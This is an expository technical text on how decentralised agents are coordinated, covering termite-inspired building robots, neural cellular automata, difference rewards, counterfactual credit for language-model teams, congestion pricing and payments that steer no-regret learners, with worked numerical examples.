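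Some recent systems give every robot a copy of the same policy. In *CoRE* (2026), a robot receives only its own camera images and joint positions, with no messages or role label, so it has to infer from what it sees which half of a shared job to do. *CHORUS* (2026) is similar, except that a prompt identifies each robot. Its training examples never combine the views of several robots. The coordination came from the human operators who demonstrated the tasks. They, rather than a critic, had an overview, and they chose ways of working together in which each robot could see what it needed to.

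### A building crew without a foreman

For some tasks a designer can prove that local rules will work. *Designing Collective Behavior in a Termite-Inspired Robot Construction Team* (Werfel, Petersen and Nagpal, 2014) describes TERMES, a system in which small wheeled robots build structures out of foam bricks and climb on the structures as they build. A robot can carry one brick, climb or descend one brick at a time, and sense only its immediate surroundings. The robots don't send each other plans or reports. Like termites, they coordinate by reacting to what others have already built.

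A user supplies the target building, and a program called a compiler turns it into a map. The map gives the final height of the stack on every square and a direction of travel between neighbouring squares. The compiler adds these directions one row at a time and backtracks if they form a loop or make a square impossible to enter or leave. In the worst case this takes time exponential in the number of squares, though typical buildings take much less. Some buildings, such as a tower with sheer sides, have no valid map. For these, Werfel, Petersen and Nagpal (2011), in *Distributed Multi-Robot Algorithms for the TERMES 3D Collective Construction System*, had simulated robots build a temporary staircase and remove it afterwards.

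Every robot repeats the same routine. It fetches a brick, walks around the building until it finds the marked starting brick, climbs up and follows the arrows. At each square it checks three things:

- The stack on this square is below its final height.
- Every neighbouring stack with an arrow into this square is either higher than this one or finished.
- Every neighbouring stack that this square has an arrow to is level with this one, unless the finished building will have a step there that is too high to climb.

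If all three hold, the robot moves on to the next square and places the brick behind it.

Suppose a row of three squares has final heights of 1, 2 and 1, and the first square already has its brick. The first robot steps down onto the middle square, which passes the checks, and leaves a brick there. The second robot reaches the middle square, which still needs a brick, but the last square is now one level lower. The third check therefore fails, and the robot moves on and puts its brick on the last square. The third robot finds the middle and last squares level and adds the final brick to the middle.

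Without the third check, the second robot would have put the middle stack at height 2 with bare ground beyond it. No robot could have climbed down that side, and work would have stopped. Werfel and colleagues proved that with the checks, any number of robots, arriving in any order, will complete any building for which the compiler finds a map. The proof relies on all the robots following the same rules, because a robot can then infer from the neighbouring stacks what must be true further away.

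More robots also save time. By the estimates in the 2011 paper, one robot placing 100 bricks, with 50 steps for each trip to fetch a brick, could need on the order of 15,000 steps. A hundred robots that never got in each other's way would need about 150.

The proof covers only the robots' logic, and their hardware sometimes failed. The team had three robots and 48 bricks. In a reliability test, one robot built a three-brick staircase ten times in four hours. It placed 27 of 30 bricks successfully, and a person had to reset it six times. The causes included dust on a sensor and a fall from the structure. Three robots working together placed 16 bricks in 31 minutes without an error, while a person reloaded the supply by hand.

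According to the Wyss Institute's *Robotic construction crew needs no foreman*, a robot that breaks down or leaves doesn't affect the others. Someone can also add or remove bricks during the work, as long as the changes respect the building rules. The guarantee doesn't cover other changes. The 2014 robots never remove bricks, so a brick placed where the structure should be empty would stay there. They also can't force a brick into a gap between two others.

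A TERMES robot doesn't know how much of the building is finished or how many other robots are working on it. But it stores the height of every stack in the finished building, which represents the overall goal as explicitly as a builder's blueprint. It is therefore unaware of the whole in only one of the relevant senses.

Werfel and colleagues also tried rules that gave the robots no blueprint. A robot walks to the end of a line of bricks, turns left or right with a certain probability, and extends the line if the squares around it are empty. These rules reliably produce a network of branching paths, but nobody can predict its exact shape, so the designer controls only the style of the result.

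### Growing an image from one cell

Neural cellular automata can produce an exact pattern without giving individual cells a map of it. Alexander Mordvintsev, a researcher at Google, and his colleagues introduced them in 2020 in *Differentiable Model of Morphogenesis*. According to Quanta Magazine (2025), he reversed the usual approach to cellular automata by starting from the pattern he wanted. Gradient descent, which also trains ordinary neural networks through small repeated corrections, then finds the rule that produces it.

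Each cell in the grid holds 16 numbers. Three give its colour, and a fourth, called alpha, shows whether it is part of the living pattern. The other 12 are hidden values with no assigned meaning, which the cells can use as memory or as signals. At each step a cell does the following:

1. It reads its own 16 numbers and estimates how steeply each of them changes across its immediate neighbourhood, horizontally and vertically. This gives 48 numbers.
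2. It feeds them into a small neural network with 128 hidden units, which returns 16 changes.
3. It adds the changes to its current numbers, but only with a probability of one half, so that the cells can't rely on a common clock.

If neither a cell nor any of its neighbours has an alpha above 0.1, all the cell's numbers go back to zero. Every cell uses the same network, which has about 8,000 weights.

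Training starts from a single living cell. After a random number of steps, the program compares the grid with the target image. Masumori, Sato and Ikegami (2026), in *Structured Fluctuations and the Information Dynamics of Self-Maintenance*, who trained such automata to grow a lizard, used 64 to 96 steps and measured the error as

L = average of (value in the cell − value in the target)²,

taken over all cells and over the three colours and alpha. Backpropagation through all the steps then corrects the weights. The hidden values don't enter the score, so training is free to use them in any way that improves the picture.

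This score measures the grid only at the moment of comparison. In the first experiments, when the rules ran for longer than in training, some patterns died out, others kept growing and a few were almost stable. Mordvintsev's team fixed this by keeping a pool of 1,024 grids. Each round of training took a sample from the pool, ran it further and put the results back, so the rule had to maintain finished lizards as well as grow new ones. In every sample, the program replaced the worst grid with one containing a single cell, so that the rule would still be able to grow a lizard from one cell.

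The team then damaged the finished patterns by deleting one half or cutting a square out of the middle. One lizard regrew most of what it had lost, although its training had not involved damage. Other rules trained with the same settings behaved differently, and their patterns could grow uncontrollably, fail to respond to the damage or self-destruct. To get reliable regrowth, the researchers erased random circles from some of the grids during training. Patterns grown with the new rules recovered much better, even from rectangular cuts, which had not been used in training.

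Later work suggests that such recovery depends a good deal on the training. *Mixtures of Neural Cellular Automata* (2025) attributes the robustness of the 2020 rules to the damage they underwent in training. In *Texture Regenerating and Grafting Using Genome-Driven Neural Cellular Automata* (2026), a rule for one texture could repair it after ordinary pool training, but a rule for several textures needed a modified procedure. Some rules generalise further. In *Smart Cellular Bricks for Decentralized Shape Classification and Damage Recovery* (2025), cells trained to work out the direction of damage to their object did so with over 90% accuracy. The same system could then guide the regrowth of a shape from just a few cells, a starting point absent from training. All of this evidence comes from trials, and nobody has a proof like the one for TERMES that a trained rule will recover from a given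 kind of damage.

A well-trained lizard returns to the same result after a disturbance, so by the working test it has a goal, at least over the range of damage it can repair. The optimiser plays no part in the repair, which involves more than the cells next to the wound. When Masumori and colleagues blocked small changes in cells beyond a certain distance from the damage, recovery became significantly worse, even though most of the lizard lay within that distance and the distant cells could still make larger changes. A cell can read only its immediate neighbours, so any influence from further away has to pass from cell to cell.

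A cell contains much less than a TERMES robot does. It has no coordinates, no picture of the lizard and no score. It has only the shared weights, which must encode the image in some form, since the same starting cell grows into something else when given different weights. The weights have ample capacity for this, as they outnumber the 6,400 colour and alpha values in the 40-by-40-pixel lizard from Masumori's experiments. But nobody can point to the weight that stores the tail the way they could point to the height of a tower on a TERMES map. This doesn't settle whether such weights count as a representation of the goal.

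The cells do get one piece of global information from their designer, a shared sense of direction. When Mordvintsev's team rotated every cell's sensors by the same angle, the same rule grew a rotated lizard without retraining. Everything else that distinguishes a cell in the tail from one in a foot must come from the numbers it holds and reads from its neighbours. The hidden values therefore probably encode something like the cell's position, even though no one designed them to and no cell has a map.

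## Giving each learning agent its own reward

A designer who can't find the right rules for the agents can let them find the rules by reinforcement learning, and choose only the reward that each one learns from. In the late 1990s, David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer, two NASA researchers, turned this idea into a research programme called "collective intelligence". The designer starts with an overall objective, G, and looks for private rewards that produce a high G when each agent tries only to increase its own reward.

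A government does something similar when it passes antitrust laws, but it has to work around what people and companies already want. As Wolpert and Tumer point out in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* (1999), the designer of artificial agents can choose their entire "psychology", and so doesn't need auctions or other ways to get honest answers from agents with their own goals. The designer also doesn't need a detailed model of the system, as long as the agents are reasonably good at increasing whatever reward they get.

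### Two conditions for a good reward

An agent's private reward is factored if, when only that agent changes its behaviour, the reward rises if and only if G rises. An agent with a factored reward can't gain by lowering G.

A private reward is learnable to the extent that it depends on the agent's own behaviour and not on everyone else's. *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems* (Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer, 1999) measures this by dividing the reward's sensitivity to small changes in the agent's own state by its sensitivity to small changes in the states of all the other agents.

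Using G itself as every agent's reward meets the first condition, because the two are then identical. It does poorly on the second, because in a large group the other agents' effects on G obscure each agent's own. The same problem arises when one reward is broadcast to every unit of a neural network.

Wolpert and Tumer's solution was to reward each agent with the difference it makes:

Dᵢ = G(everyone's actions) − G(the same actions with agent i's removed).

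They called this the "wonderful life utility", after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees what his town would have been like without him. It is now usually called the difference reward. Removing an action can also mean replacing it with a fixed default.

This reward is factored because its second term doesn't depend on what agent i does, so any change in agent i's action changes Dᵢ and G by the same amount. The reward is also more learnable than G, because much of what the other agents do affects both terms equally and cancels out. Some of their influence usually remains. Tumer and Wolpert note in *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* that, in general, a factored set of rewards can't free every agent's reward from the influence of the others.

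### The bar problem

The economist Brian Arthur's bar problem shows how much the choice of reward matters. In a small version, fifteen agents each choose one of three nights to go to a bar. A night with y guests is worth y·exp(−y/2), which is highest with two guests. A lone guest has no company, and a crowd spoils the evening. G is the total value of the three nights.

If the agents spread out evenly, with five on each night, G is 1.23. If two go on each of two nights and the other eleven go on the third, G is 1.52, the maximum. The bar is too small for everyone, so the best plan is to keep two nights uncrowded by letting the third be overcrowded.

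| Guests on a night | Value of the night | Each guest's share | Each guest's difference reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.607 | 0.607 | 0.607 |
| 2 | 0.736 | 0.368 | 0.129 |
| 3 | 0.669 | 0.223 | −0.066 |
| 5 | 0.410 | 0.082 | −0.131 |
| 6 | 0.299 | 0.050 | −0.112 |
| 11 | 0.045 | 0.004 | −0.022 |
| 12 | 0.030 | 0.002 | −0.015 |

An obvious reward is an equal share of the night's value. These shares add up to G, but an agent can raise its own share while lowering G, so the shares are not factored. A share always shrinks as a night fills up, so agents keep moving to emptier nights until the numbers are even. Starting from the best split, one of the eleven guests on the crowded night could raise its share from 0.004 to 0.223 by joining a night with two guests, which would lower G by 0.044.

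Under the difference reward, each guest at an even split gets −0.131, because every night would be better with one fewer guest. An agent that switches to another night becomes its sixth guest and gets −0.112, because an extra guest does less harm on a night that is already overcrowded. Switching therefore raises both the agent's reward and G by 0.019.

After that the fuller night attracts still more guests. Every move that benefits the agent making it also raises G, so the agents can't return to an earlier arrangement, and they stop only when two nights have two guests each and the third has eleven. A guest on the crowded night then gets −0.022 and would get −0.066 as the third guest on a quiet night. This is the only equilibrium, except that any of the three nights can be the crowded one.

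The difference reward for a night depends only on that night's attendance, so an agent can learn from it without finding out how many guests came on the other nights or how the designer calculates G. The reward ranks the agent's own options in the same order as G does, but an agent that seeks it doesn't thereby want a high G. If other agents raise G by moving between the two nights that this agent doesn't attend, its reward stays the same, whereas an agent that wanted a high G would be better off.

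In the original experiments, Wolpert and colleagues used 168 agents and seven nights, with each night at its best with six guests. Every agent kept an estimate of what each night would pay, adjusted it after each visit, and mostly chose nights with high estimates. The table gives a typical result after 2,000 weeks:

| Private reward | Attendance | Value of G in a week |
|---|---|---|
| Difference reward | Six guests on each of six nights, 132 on the seventh | 13.05 |
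| G itself | In between | 6.01 |
| Share of the night's value | Roughly even | 3.25 |

The best possible split is worth 13.24. Agents that received G itself also reached the optimum, but took 6,500 weeks, more than 30 times as long as agents with the difference reward. When only one night of the week counted, they took about five times as long.

### Packet routing and Braess's paradox

Internet routers commonly send each packet along the path that looks quickest for it and ignore the delay this causes other packets. As a result, adding a connection to a network can slow all of its traffic, which is called Braess's paradox. *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (Wolpert and Tumer, 2002) explains the paradox with an example about roads.

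Two roads connect a pair of towns. Each has a narrow stretch, where every traveller's delay is 10x when x travellers use it, and a wide stretch, where the delay is 50 + x. One road starts with its narrow stretch and the other ends with it. If six travellers split evenly between the roads, each has a total delay of 30 + 53 = 83.

Adding a link between the roads lets a traveller use both narrow stretches and avoid the wide ones. The delay on the link is 10 + x, where x is the number of travellers using it. The first traveller to try this route has a total delay of 30 + 11 + 40 = 81, which is 2 less than before. Others follow until two travellers use each of the three routes. Everyone then has a delay of 92, and nobody can reduce it by switching alone.

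With the difference reward, the first traveller would not have switched roads. Switching lowers that traveller's own cost by 2 and saves the two left on the original road 1 each, but it puts a fourth traveller on the other road's narrow stretch, which raises the cost for the three already there by 10 each. The total cost therefore rises by 26, and the traveller's difference reward falls by the same amount.

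Wolpert, Tumer and Frank, in *Using Collective Intelligence to Route Internet Traffic*, tested this kind of reward on two small simulated networks with light, medium and heavy traffic, averaging over 50 runs. Each packet carried a running total of the extra delay caused by traffic to its destination. The destination then sent the totals back to the routers. The results were:

- Routers that knew the load on the whole network and chose the shortest path had delays 12.5% worse than the optimum.
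- Routers with the same knowledge and the difference reward reached the optimum.
- Routers that had to estimate the difference reward from local observations came 36% closer to the optimum than the shortest-path routers did.

The last result is less impressive than it looks, because some of these routers' decisions relied on information about the whole network. As a precaution, the researchers had them choose at random between the path they had learned and the shortest path calculated with full knowledge.

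Wolpert and Tumer also simulated four networks with and without extra links. In one of them, under a light load, the extra link raised the average cost per packet from 8.07 to 10.40 with shortest-path routing. With a version of the difference reward, the cost fell to 7.88. Across the four networks, routers using this reward almost always avoided Braess's paradox, but here too an algorithm with full knowledge made about half of their decisions. Without that algorithm, they did worse than shortest-path routing in the largest network.

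### Agents that depend on one another

The proof that the difference reward is factored fails if an agent's action changes what other agents do. Suppose two musicians always play on whichever night their singer chooses. On Friday the bar earns 1 with the singer and 0 without. On Saturday the musicians fill the bar by themselves, so it earns 3 with or without the singer. The singer's difference reward is 1 on Friday and 0 on Saturday, so the singer chooses Friday and the bar earns 1 instead of 3.

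The calculation goes wrong because it removes the singer but leaves in place the musicians who were there only because of the singer. Wolpert and Tumer instead remove everything the agent's action affects, which they call its effect set. With all three performers removed together, Saturday is worth 3 and Friday 1, and the singer makes the right choice.

Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer describe a similar problem in *General Principles of Learning-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, using a modified bar experiment. Each "leader" had two "followers" that had to attend on the same night as the leader, and the researchers chose the payoffs to make separate difference rewards as harmful as possible. Performance started badly and got worse. After 500 weeks, a program put agents whose choices had been closely correlated into groups of three and gave each group a common reward. Performance quickly rose to the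 optimum.

This is a good example of a run-time optimiser that changes the agents' rewards while they learn. It worked partly because the followers' choices matched their leader's perfectly. Effects that spread slowly through a large system are harder to trace. For example, a router's decision changes later traffic, which changes what other routers learn. Wolpert and Tumer ignored most such effects in their routing experiments and acknowledged that they had estimated the effect sets poorly.

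Even with a perfectly factored reward, agents can miss improvements that require several of them to change at once, because the reward guarantees only that no agent can gain by lowering G on its own. The two robots in the earlier example earn 10 points if both lift a table and lose 12 if only one does. If neither is lifting, a robot that starts lifting alone gets a difference reward of −12, so both leave the table where it is.

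One proposed remedy, called D++, adds imaginary copies of an agent and calculates how the score would change. A robot at one end of a table, with an imaginary copy of itself at the other, would learn that lifting is worth 10 points. This helps if the missing partner would have to do the same thing as the robot, but seems less promising if the partner would have to do something different.

### Estimating what would have happened

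In the bar problem, the designer can calculate G without one agent just by subtracting one guest. Most tasks have no such formula, so the designer has to simulate the same situation again without the agent. Tumer and Adrian Agogino did this for air traffic in 2007, running one extra simulation for each agent.

Later researchers tried to learn the missing comparison instead. In 2018 Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced COMA, short for counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients. COMA trains a central critic to predict the team's total reward for each action an agent could take. The agent's credit for its chosen action a is

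credit(a) = Q(a) − Σ π(b)·Q(b),

where Q is the critic's prediction, π(b) is the probability that the agent would choose action b, and the sum covers all its possible actions. The agent thus gets credit for doing better than it would on average, given what its teammates did.

Tumer and Wolpert had already proposed subtracting the average over an agent's actions, calling it "aristocrat utility". In their test, each of 100 agents decided whether to include one faulty measuring device in a set, aiming to make the errors cancel. Agents with this reward did best, and agents that received G had great difficulty learning. With 1,000 devices, the advantage of aristocrat utility over a simple search grew to as much as twentyfold. Results with the plain difference reward improved no faster than random choice as the number of devices increased.

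Value decomposition, as in VDN and QMIX, avoids the comparison altogether.

A learned critic takes less computation than repeated simulation, but recent evidence suggests that it can be much worse. In *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark*, Moghaddasi (2026) had eight agents fight simulated fires with hand crews, bulldozers and aircraft. The simulator could return to any moment and replay a step without one agent's firefighting. It used the same random numbers both times, so any difference between the two runs came only from that agent. With separate random numbers, the variance of the reward was 934 times as large.

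Moghaddasi trained eight teams with each type of feedback, using the same basic learning algorithm, and tested them on thirty new fires. The burn score measures how long the land burned, so lower is better:

| Feedback to each agent | Burn score |
|---|---|
| The team's reward | 26.6% |
| Reward for working on or next to the fire | 24.7% |
| Difference reward from replay | 20.9% |
| Credit from a COMA-style critic | 27.0% |

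The difference reward beat each of the others in all eight comparisons. The critics that Moghaddasi examined predicted the team's total reward very well, but the credit they gave to individual actions was at least nine times too large. They also ranked the twenty possible actions almost identically for crews, bulldozers and aircraft. Credit depends only on the small differences between actions, which a critic can get wrong even when it predicts the total accurately.

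These results come from one simulator. Four of the eight teams with a COMA-style critic had stopped learning by the end, but preventing this didn't make the critic any better than the shared reward. The replayed difference reward covers only one step, so if a strip of cleared ground stops the fire several steps later, the agent gets no reward for that when it clears the ground.

### Removing an agent from a team of language models

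When language models work together through text, a designer can rerun the conversation from any point. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) describes crediting each agent by how much the team's result changes without it. *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) tries a similar reward for agents that each contribute findings on one region to a final report. One drawback, according to the paper, is that the reward also reflects how well the agent writing the report copes with missing findings, which don't occur in normal use.

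Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Trace Is the State* that more trials don't remove this distortion. They instead keep the agent and replace its message with others it might have written. The remaining agents finish the task several times from each version, and a message gets credit for leading to better results than its alternatives. Apart from random variation, the estimate is exact as long as the record contains everything that affects the later agents, including tool results and stored memories.

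Chen and colleagues trained a team in which one model planned the solution to a maths problem and another wrote it out. The team scored 82.8% on the MATH500 problems, compared with 74.5% when both models received one score for the whole run and 69.3% with a central critic.

Assigning credit was harder in longer chains. The researchers split their trials in half and checked whether both halves ranked the possible opening messages in the same order. The correlation was 0.64 in a chain of two agents and 0.01 in a chain of ten. In the longer chain, the choice of opening message had very little effect on the final result, so there was little credit to assign.

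### Learning the rewards from judgements of the whole

Some objectives are easier to judge afterwards than to turn into rewards for individual actions. Caftory, Zemach and colleagues (2026), in *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?*, trained a neural network to work out those rewards. Their five agents gathered apples that grew back faster when other apples were nearby, so picking the last few ruined the orchard for everyone. The agents could also tag one another, which temporarily removed the tagged agent from the game.

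A program scored each complete game on an overall objective, such as the total harvest. From pairs of games, the network learned to assign a reward to every combination of what an agent saw and what it did, so that the better game would have the higher total. If the rewards in games x and y add up to sₓ and s_y, the predicted probability that x is the better game is

exp(sₓ) / (exp(sₓ) + exp(s_y)).

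Each agent then learned from the rewards the network gave it for its own actions. The agent saw only a small part of the orchard and had no access to the overall objective.

When agents trained with the same learning algorithm received one point for each apple they ate, they stripped the orchard and never recovered. With the learned rewards, they settled into harvesting sustainably. In one version of the method, the network learned to give a smaller reward for eating an isolated apple, without being programmed to do so.

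Caftory and colleagues don't claim that the network divides credit correctly, and there is no proof that its rewards are factored. They tested it on a single game with similar agents, and the judgements came from formulas, which are more consistent than human judgements would be.

Their experiments also show that something left out of G can get worse. When the program judged games only by total harvest, one version of the method achieved a good harvest, but equality between the agents steadily declined. Judging by harvest multiplied by equality corrected this without reducing the harvest.

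The bar problem has the same flaw. Its best solution sends 132 of the 168 agents to a night worth practically nothing, because G measures only the total value, not who gets it. If the designer had wanted most agents to enjoy themselves, the agents would still fill that night, and none would have the information to notice the mistake.

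## Prices and payments for agents with goals of their own

Wolpert and Tumer could set each agent's reward freely because they built the agents. If the agents are people, companies or somebody else's AI, a central optimiser can't replace their goals, but it can change which action suits them best by charging or paying them for particular actions.

### A price on a shared link

Suppose two senders share a network link that can carry 10 units of data per second. Sending at rate x is worth log x to the first and 3 log x to the second (natural logarithms), so both gain from a higher rate, but each extra unit is worth less than the one before. The link charges a price p per unit. A sender with value w log x gains from raising its rate as long as extra capacity is worth more than p per unit. At rate x it is worth w/x per unit, the slope of w log x, so the sender stops at x = w/p.

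The program that runs the link has neither formula. It measures only the total rate, and adjusts the price at each step:

new price = old price + 0.01 × (total rate − 10).

| Price | First sender | Second sender | Total rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.200 | 5.00 | 15.00 | 20.00 |
| 0.300 | 3.33 | 10.00 | 13.33 |
| 0.333 | 3.00 | 9.00 | 12.00 |
| 0.353 | 2.83 | 8.49 | 11.32 |
| … | … | … | … |
| 0.400 | 2.50 | 7.50 | 10.00 |

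At a price of 0.4 the senders exactly fill the link. These rates also give the highest possible total value, 6.96, compared with 6.44 for an even split. One more unit of capacity is worth 0.4 to each sender, so moving capacity from one to the other can't raise the total.

Neither sender knows this total, and the link's program never receives information about what the rates are worth. The overall objective appears only in the designer's analysis, yet the system returns to maximising it after a disturbance. For example, if a third sender joins with value log x, the price rises to 0.5 and the rates settle at 2, 6 and 2, which is again the best split.

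In 1998 the mathematician Frank Kelly and two colleagues showed that prices of this kind can lead a whole network to the rates with the highest total value. Steven Low and David Lapsley published a similar scheme the following year. Low later showed that the internet's standard congestion control can be analysed in the same way. A sender's program slows down when packets are lost or delayed, and the loss or delay acts as the price. Engineers had designed these programs in the 1980s without writing down any total to maximise.

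The economist Friedrich Hayek made a similar point about markets in 1945. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises and people use less of it, without needing to know whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for tin. Hayek meant this as an argument against central planning, whereas the designer of a network uses prices as a planning tool.

The calculation assumes that senders take the price as given. If the second sender realised that asking for less would lower the price, it could hold its rate at about 5.66. The price would fall to 0.23, and the sender's value minus its payments would rise from 3.04 to 3.90, while the total value would drop from 6.96 to 6.67. This matters less on a link with thousands of senders, because none of them has much influence on the price. The internet has a different weakness, because a lost packet costs the sender no money. Senders slow down after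 a loss because their programs are written that way, and a program that ignored losses could take more than its share.

### Actions that bid for their turn

Prices can also coordinate the parts of a single program. In Chang and Kaushik's *Decentralized reinforcement learning* (2020), each possible action is a small agent that bids for the right to act. The highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. An agent's bid affects whether it wins but not what it pays, so it does best by bidding exactly what its turn is worth to it. The winner acts, collects any reward, and sells the resulting situation to the winner of the next auction.

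Suppose the program stands outside a closed room containing a prize worth 10, and income received one step later is worth 90% as much. Once the door is open, "take the prize" will bid 10. "Open the door" earns nothing directly, but it can expect to receive that 10 one step later, so it bids 9 and beats "pick up the coin", which is worth 5. Money from the prize flows back to the action that made it possible, which is a form of credit assignment. Every action also has a duplicate that makes the same bid, so the second-highest bid equals the highest and the winner passes on the full value.

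Chang and Kaushik prove that when all the actions bid truthfully, the one that is best in the long run always wins. In a small grid world, their program adapted to a new destination much faster than a conventional one choosing among the same options. But Chang and Kaushik had built the bidders themselves and made them seek profit. An optimiser dealing with somebody else's agents has to work with the rewards those agents already have.

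### Paying learners to change what they do

*Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2026) studies how far payments can steer such agents. The central optimiser is a mediator that watches agents play the same game for T rounds. Each agent's reward in a round lies between 0 and 1. The mediator can add payments but can't impose fines, forbid actions or change the rules. It knows the game and has chosen an equilibrium it wants the agents to play.

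The only assumption about the agents is that they are no-regret learners. An agent's regret is the difference between what the best single strategy would have earned over the rounds so far, payments included, and what the agent earned. For a no-regret learner, this difference grows more slowly than the number of rounds. Typical algorithms keep it to around √T after T rounds, which is 100 points after 10,000 rounds, or 0.01 per round. The agents can learn from their own results, so they don't need to know what the mediator is trying to achieve. Announcing a promise in words might reveal the target, though.

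A mediator that could spend without limit could buy any outcome, but one with a fixed total budget, however large, can fail to steer the agents. Zhang and colleagues prove this with two agents who have settled on the worse of two equilibria. To make that equilibrium unstable in any round, the mediator has to offer more than half a point. The agents can take the payment in those rounds and then return to the worse equilibrium. A budget of B covers at most 2B such rounds, and the agents' regret stays within the usual limit throughout.

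The budget therefore has to grow with the number of rounds, but the average payment per round can still shrink to zero. In a game where everyone makes one simultaneous choice per round, the mediator uses this rule for each agent:

- If everyone plays the target action, the agent gets a small bonus, α.
- If the agent plays its target action and somebody else doesn't, the agent gets 1 + α.
- If the agent plays anything else, it gets nothing.

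The larger payment makes up for whatever the agent loses because of the others, so the target action is better than any alternative by at least α, whatever the others do. An agent loses at least α each time it departs from the target, so if its total regret is about √T, it can depart at most √T/α times. The mediator sets α at about T^(−1/4), so the agent departs in at most T^(3/4) of the T rounds, a fraction T^(−1/4). The average payment consists of the bonus and the compensation paid in those few rounds, and both shrink at the same rate.

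The average payment is about 0.1 after 10,000 rounds and 0.01 after 100 million, leaving out constants that depend on the game. A smaller bonus would cost less per round, but the agents would take longer to learn from it.

### A cheap game and an expensive one

In a stag hunt, two hunters each choose between Stag and Hare. Catching a stag takes both of them and is worth 1 to each. A hare is worth 0.6 whatever the other does, and a hunter who goes for the stag alone gets nothing. It is an equilibrium for both to choose Stag, and also for both to choose Hare. Stag is the better choice only if the other hunter is more than 60% likely to choose it too, so two learners who start out choosing at random will probably end up with hares. In Zhang and colleagues' simulations of a similar game, learners without payments reached the better equilibrium from only one of four starting points.

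Now the mediator promises 1 point to any hunter who goes for the stag alone.

| Hunter's choice | Partner plays Stag | Partner plays Hare |
|---|---|---|
| Hare | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Stag, without the promise | 1 | 0 |
| Stag, with the promise | 1 | 1 |

Stag is now better by 0.4 whatever the other hunter does, so both hunters learn to choose it. After that, nobody hunts alone and the mediator pays nothing. The mediator also pays little during the transition. Each choice of Hare adds at least 0.4 to a hunter's regret, so a hunter with a total regret of 100 after 10,000 rounds has chosen Hare at most 250 times, and the mediator has paid the partner at most 250 points, or 0.025 per round. The mediator doesn't need to offer a permanent bonus, because a hunter who switched at this equilibrium would lose 0.4.

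Promising a larger payment can reduce the total paid. With a promise of only 0.7, Stag would beat Hare by just 0.1 when the partner chooses Hare. The same regret would then allow up to 1,000 choices of Hare, and payments of up to 700 points.

In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, the mediator can't rely on a promise that never comes due, because players are tempted to defect even when both cooperate. Dividing the payoffs from the earlier example by five gives each player 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 1 and the other player gets 0. When both cooperate, either could therefore gain 0.4 by defecting. To keep both cooperating, the mediator has to pay each player at least 0.4 in every round, or 8,000 points in total over 10,000 rounds.

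This lower limit follows from the definition of regret. If the other player nearly always cooperates, permanent defection would have earned about 1 per round. A no-regret learner must do about as well, but the game itself gives a cooperator only 0.6, so payments must cover the difference. More far-sighted players might cooperate without payment for fear of retaliation, but regret is calculated with the other player's moves held fixed, which excludes retaliation.

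Monderer and Tennenholtz (2011), in *K-Implementation*, give a general formula for such costs. They assume only that players avoid dominated strategies, meaning those for which some alternative is never worse and sometimes better. The cheapest way to secure a particular outcome z then costs

k(z) = Σᵢ [the most player i could get by switching alone from z − what player i gets at z].

Each term is zero when both hunters choose Stag and 0.4 for mutual cooperation. In general, the cost is zero if and only if the outcome is an equilibrium. A mediator that pays self-interested agents can therefore choose among the equilibria of their game almost for free, but it has to keep paying to sustain any other outcome.

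Monderer and Tennenholtz give an example in which promised payments steer two agents at no cost. Each agent chooses between a fast service provider, worth 6 to a lone user, and a slow one, worth 4. If both choose the same provider, its value to each is halved. An interested party promises to pay the first agent 10 if both choose the fast provider, and the second agent 10 if both choose the slow one. The first agent now does better with the fast provider whatever the second does, and the second does better with the slow one whatever the first does. They therefore choose different providers, and the interested party owes neither payment.

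This works only if the agents believe the promises, so the interested party must have the money to keep them, even though it expects never to spend it. It also needs to know which outcome it wants. If several outcomes would be acceptable, finding the cheapest way to secure one of them is NP-hard, so there is probably no fast method that works for every game.

### When the mediator sees only the moves

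In a game with several moves, such as poker, a player's strategy includes what the player would do in situations that never arise. If the mediator can see complete strategies, it can still steer the players with payments below a fixed limit, and the average payment again shrinks at the rate T^(−1/4). If it sees only the moves that players actually make, no fixed limit on the payment per round is enough for every game.

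Zhang and colleagues prove this with a larger stag hunt for n players. In each round, one of n + 1 equally likely cases occurs. In n of them, only one player moves, and gets 0.5 for Hare and nothing for Stag. In the remaining case, the players move one after another, starting with a random player. They each get 1 if everyone chooses Stag, but as soon as one player chooses Hare, the game ends and nobody gets anything. Players choose without knowing which case has occurred.

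Suppose everyone is choosing Hare and the mediator wants to persuade one player to try Stag. Paying the player for choosing Stag when moving alone would work, but the mediator would have to keep paying after everyone had switched, because it can't see what the others would have done. The mediator gets useful evidence only when the player moves first in the group case and chooses Stag, and the next player chooses Hare. This can happen in only one round in n(n + 1), while choosing Stag loses the player 0.5 in one round in n + 1. To cover that loss, the payment must exceed n/2. With 20 players, that is more than 10 points in a game where nobody can earn more than 1.

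The mediator can still succeed if its largest payment can grow slowly with the number of rounds, T. It pays a small bonus when everyone visibly follows the target. Otherwise, it pays a large sum to each player who visibly followed it. The average payment then shrinks at the rate T^(−1/8), so cutting it to a tenth takes 100 million times as many rounds, compared with 10,000 times as many at the earlier rate.

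The experimental results look better than the theoretical ones. In most of the benchmark games that Zhang and colleagues tried, a fixed maximum payment of 8 or less was enough to bring a standard learning algorithm exactly to the target. In these experiments, the researchers had calculated the best equilibrium beforehand.

A mediator can't steer agents to every equilibrium with payments alone. If the target equilibrium requires agents to randomise, the mediator may also have to recommend moves to them, which means controlling part of what they know.

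### Learners that can be lured

A mediator that only gives money away can still leave the agents worse off. Suppose both hunters are already catching stags, and the mediator promises 0.5 to anyone who chooses Hare while the other chooses Stag. Against a stag hunter, Hare now earns 1.1 and Stag earns 1. Against a hare hunter, Hare already earned more than Stag. Both hunters learn to choose Hare, so the mediator no longer pays anything, and each hunter earns 0.6 instead of 1.

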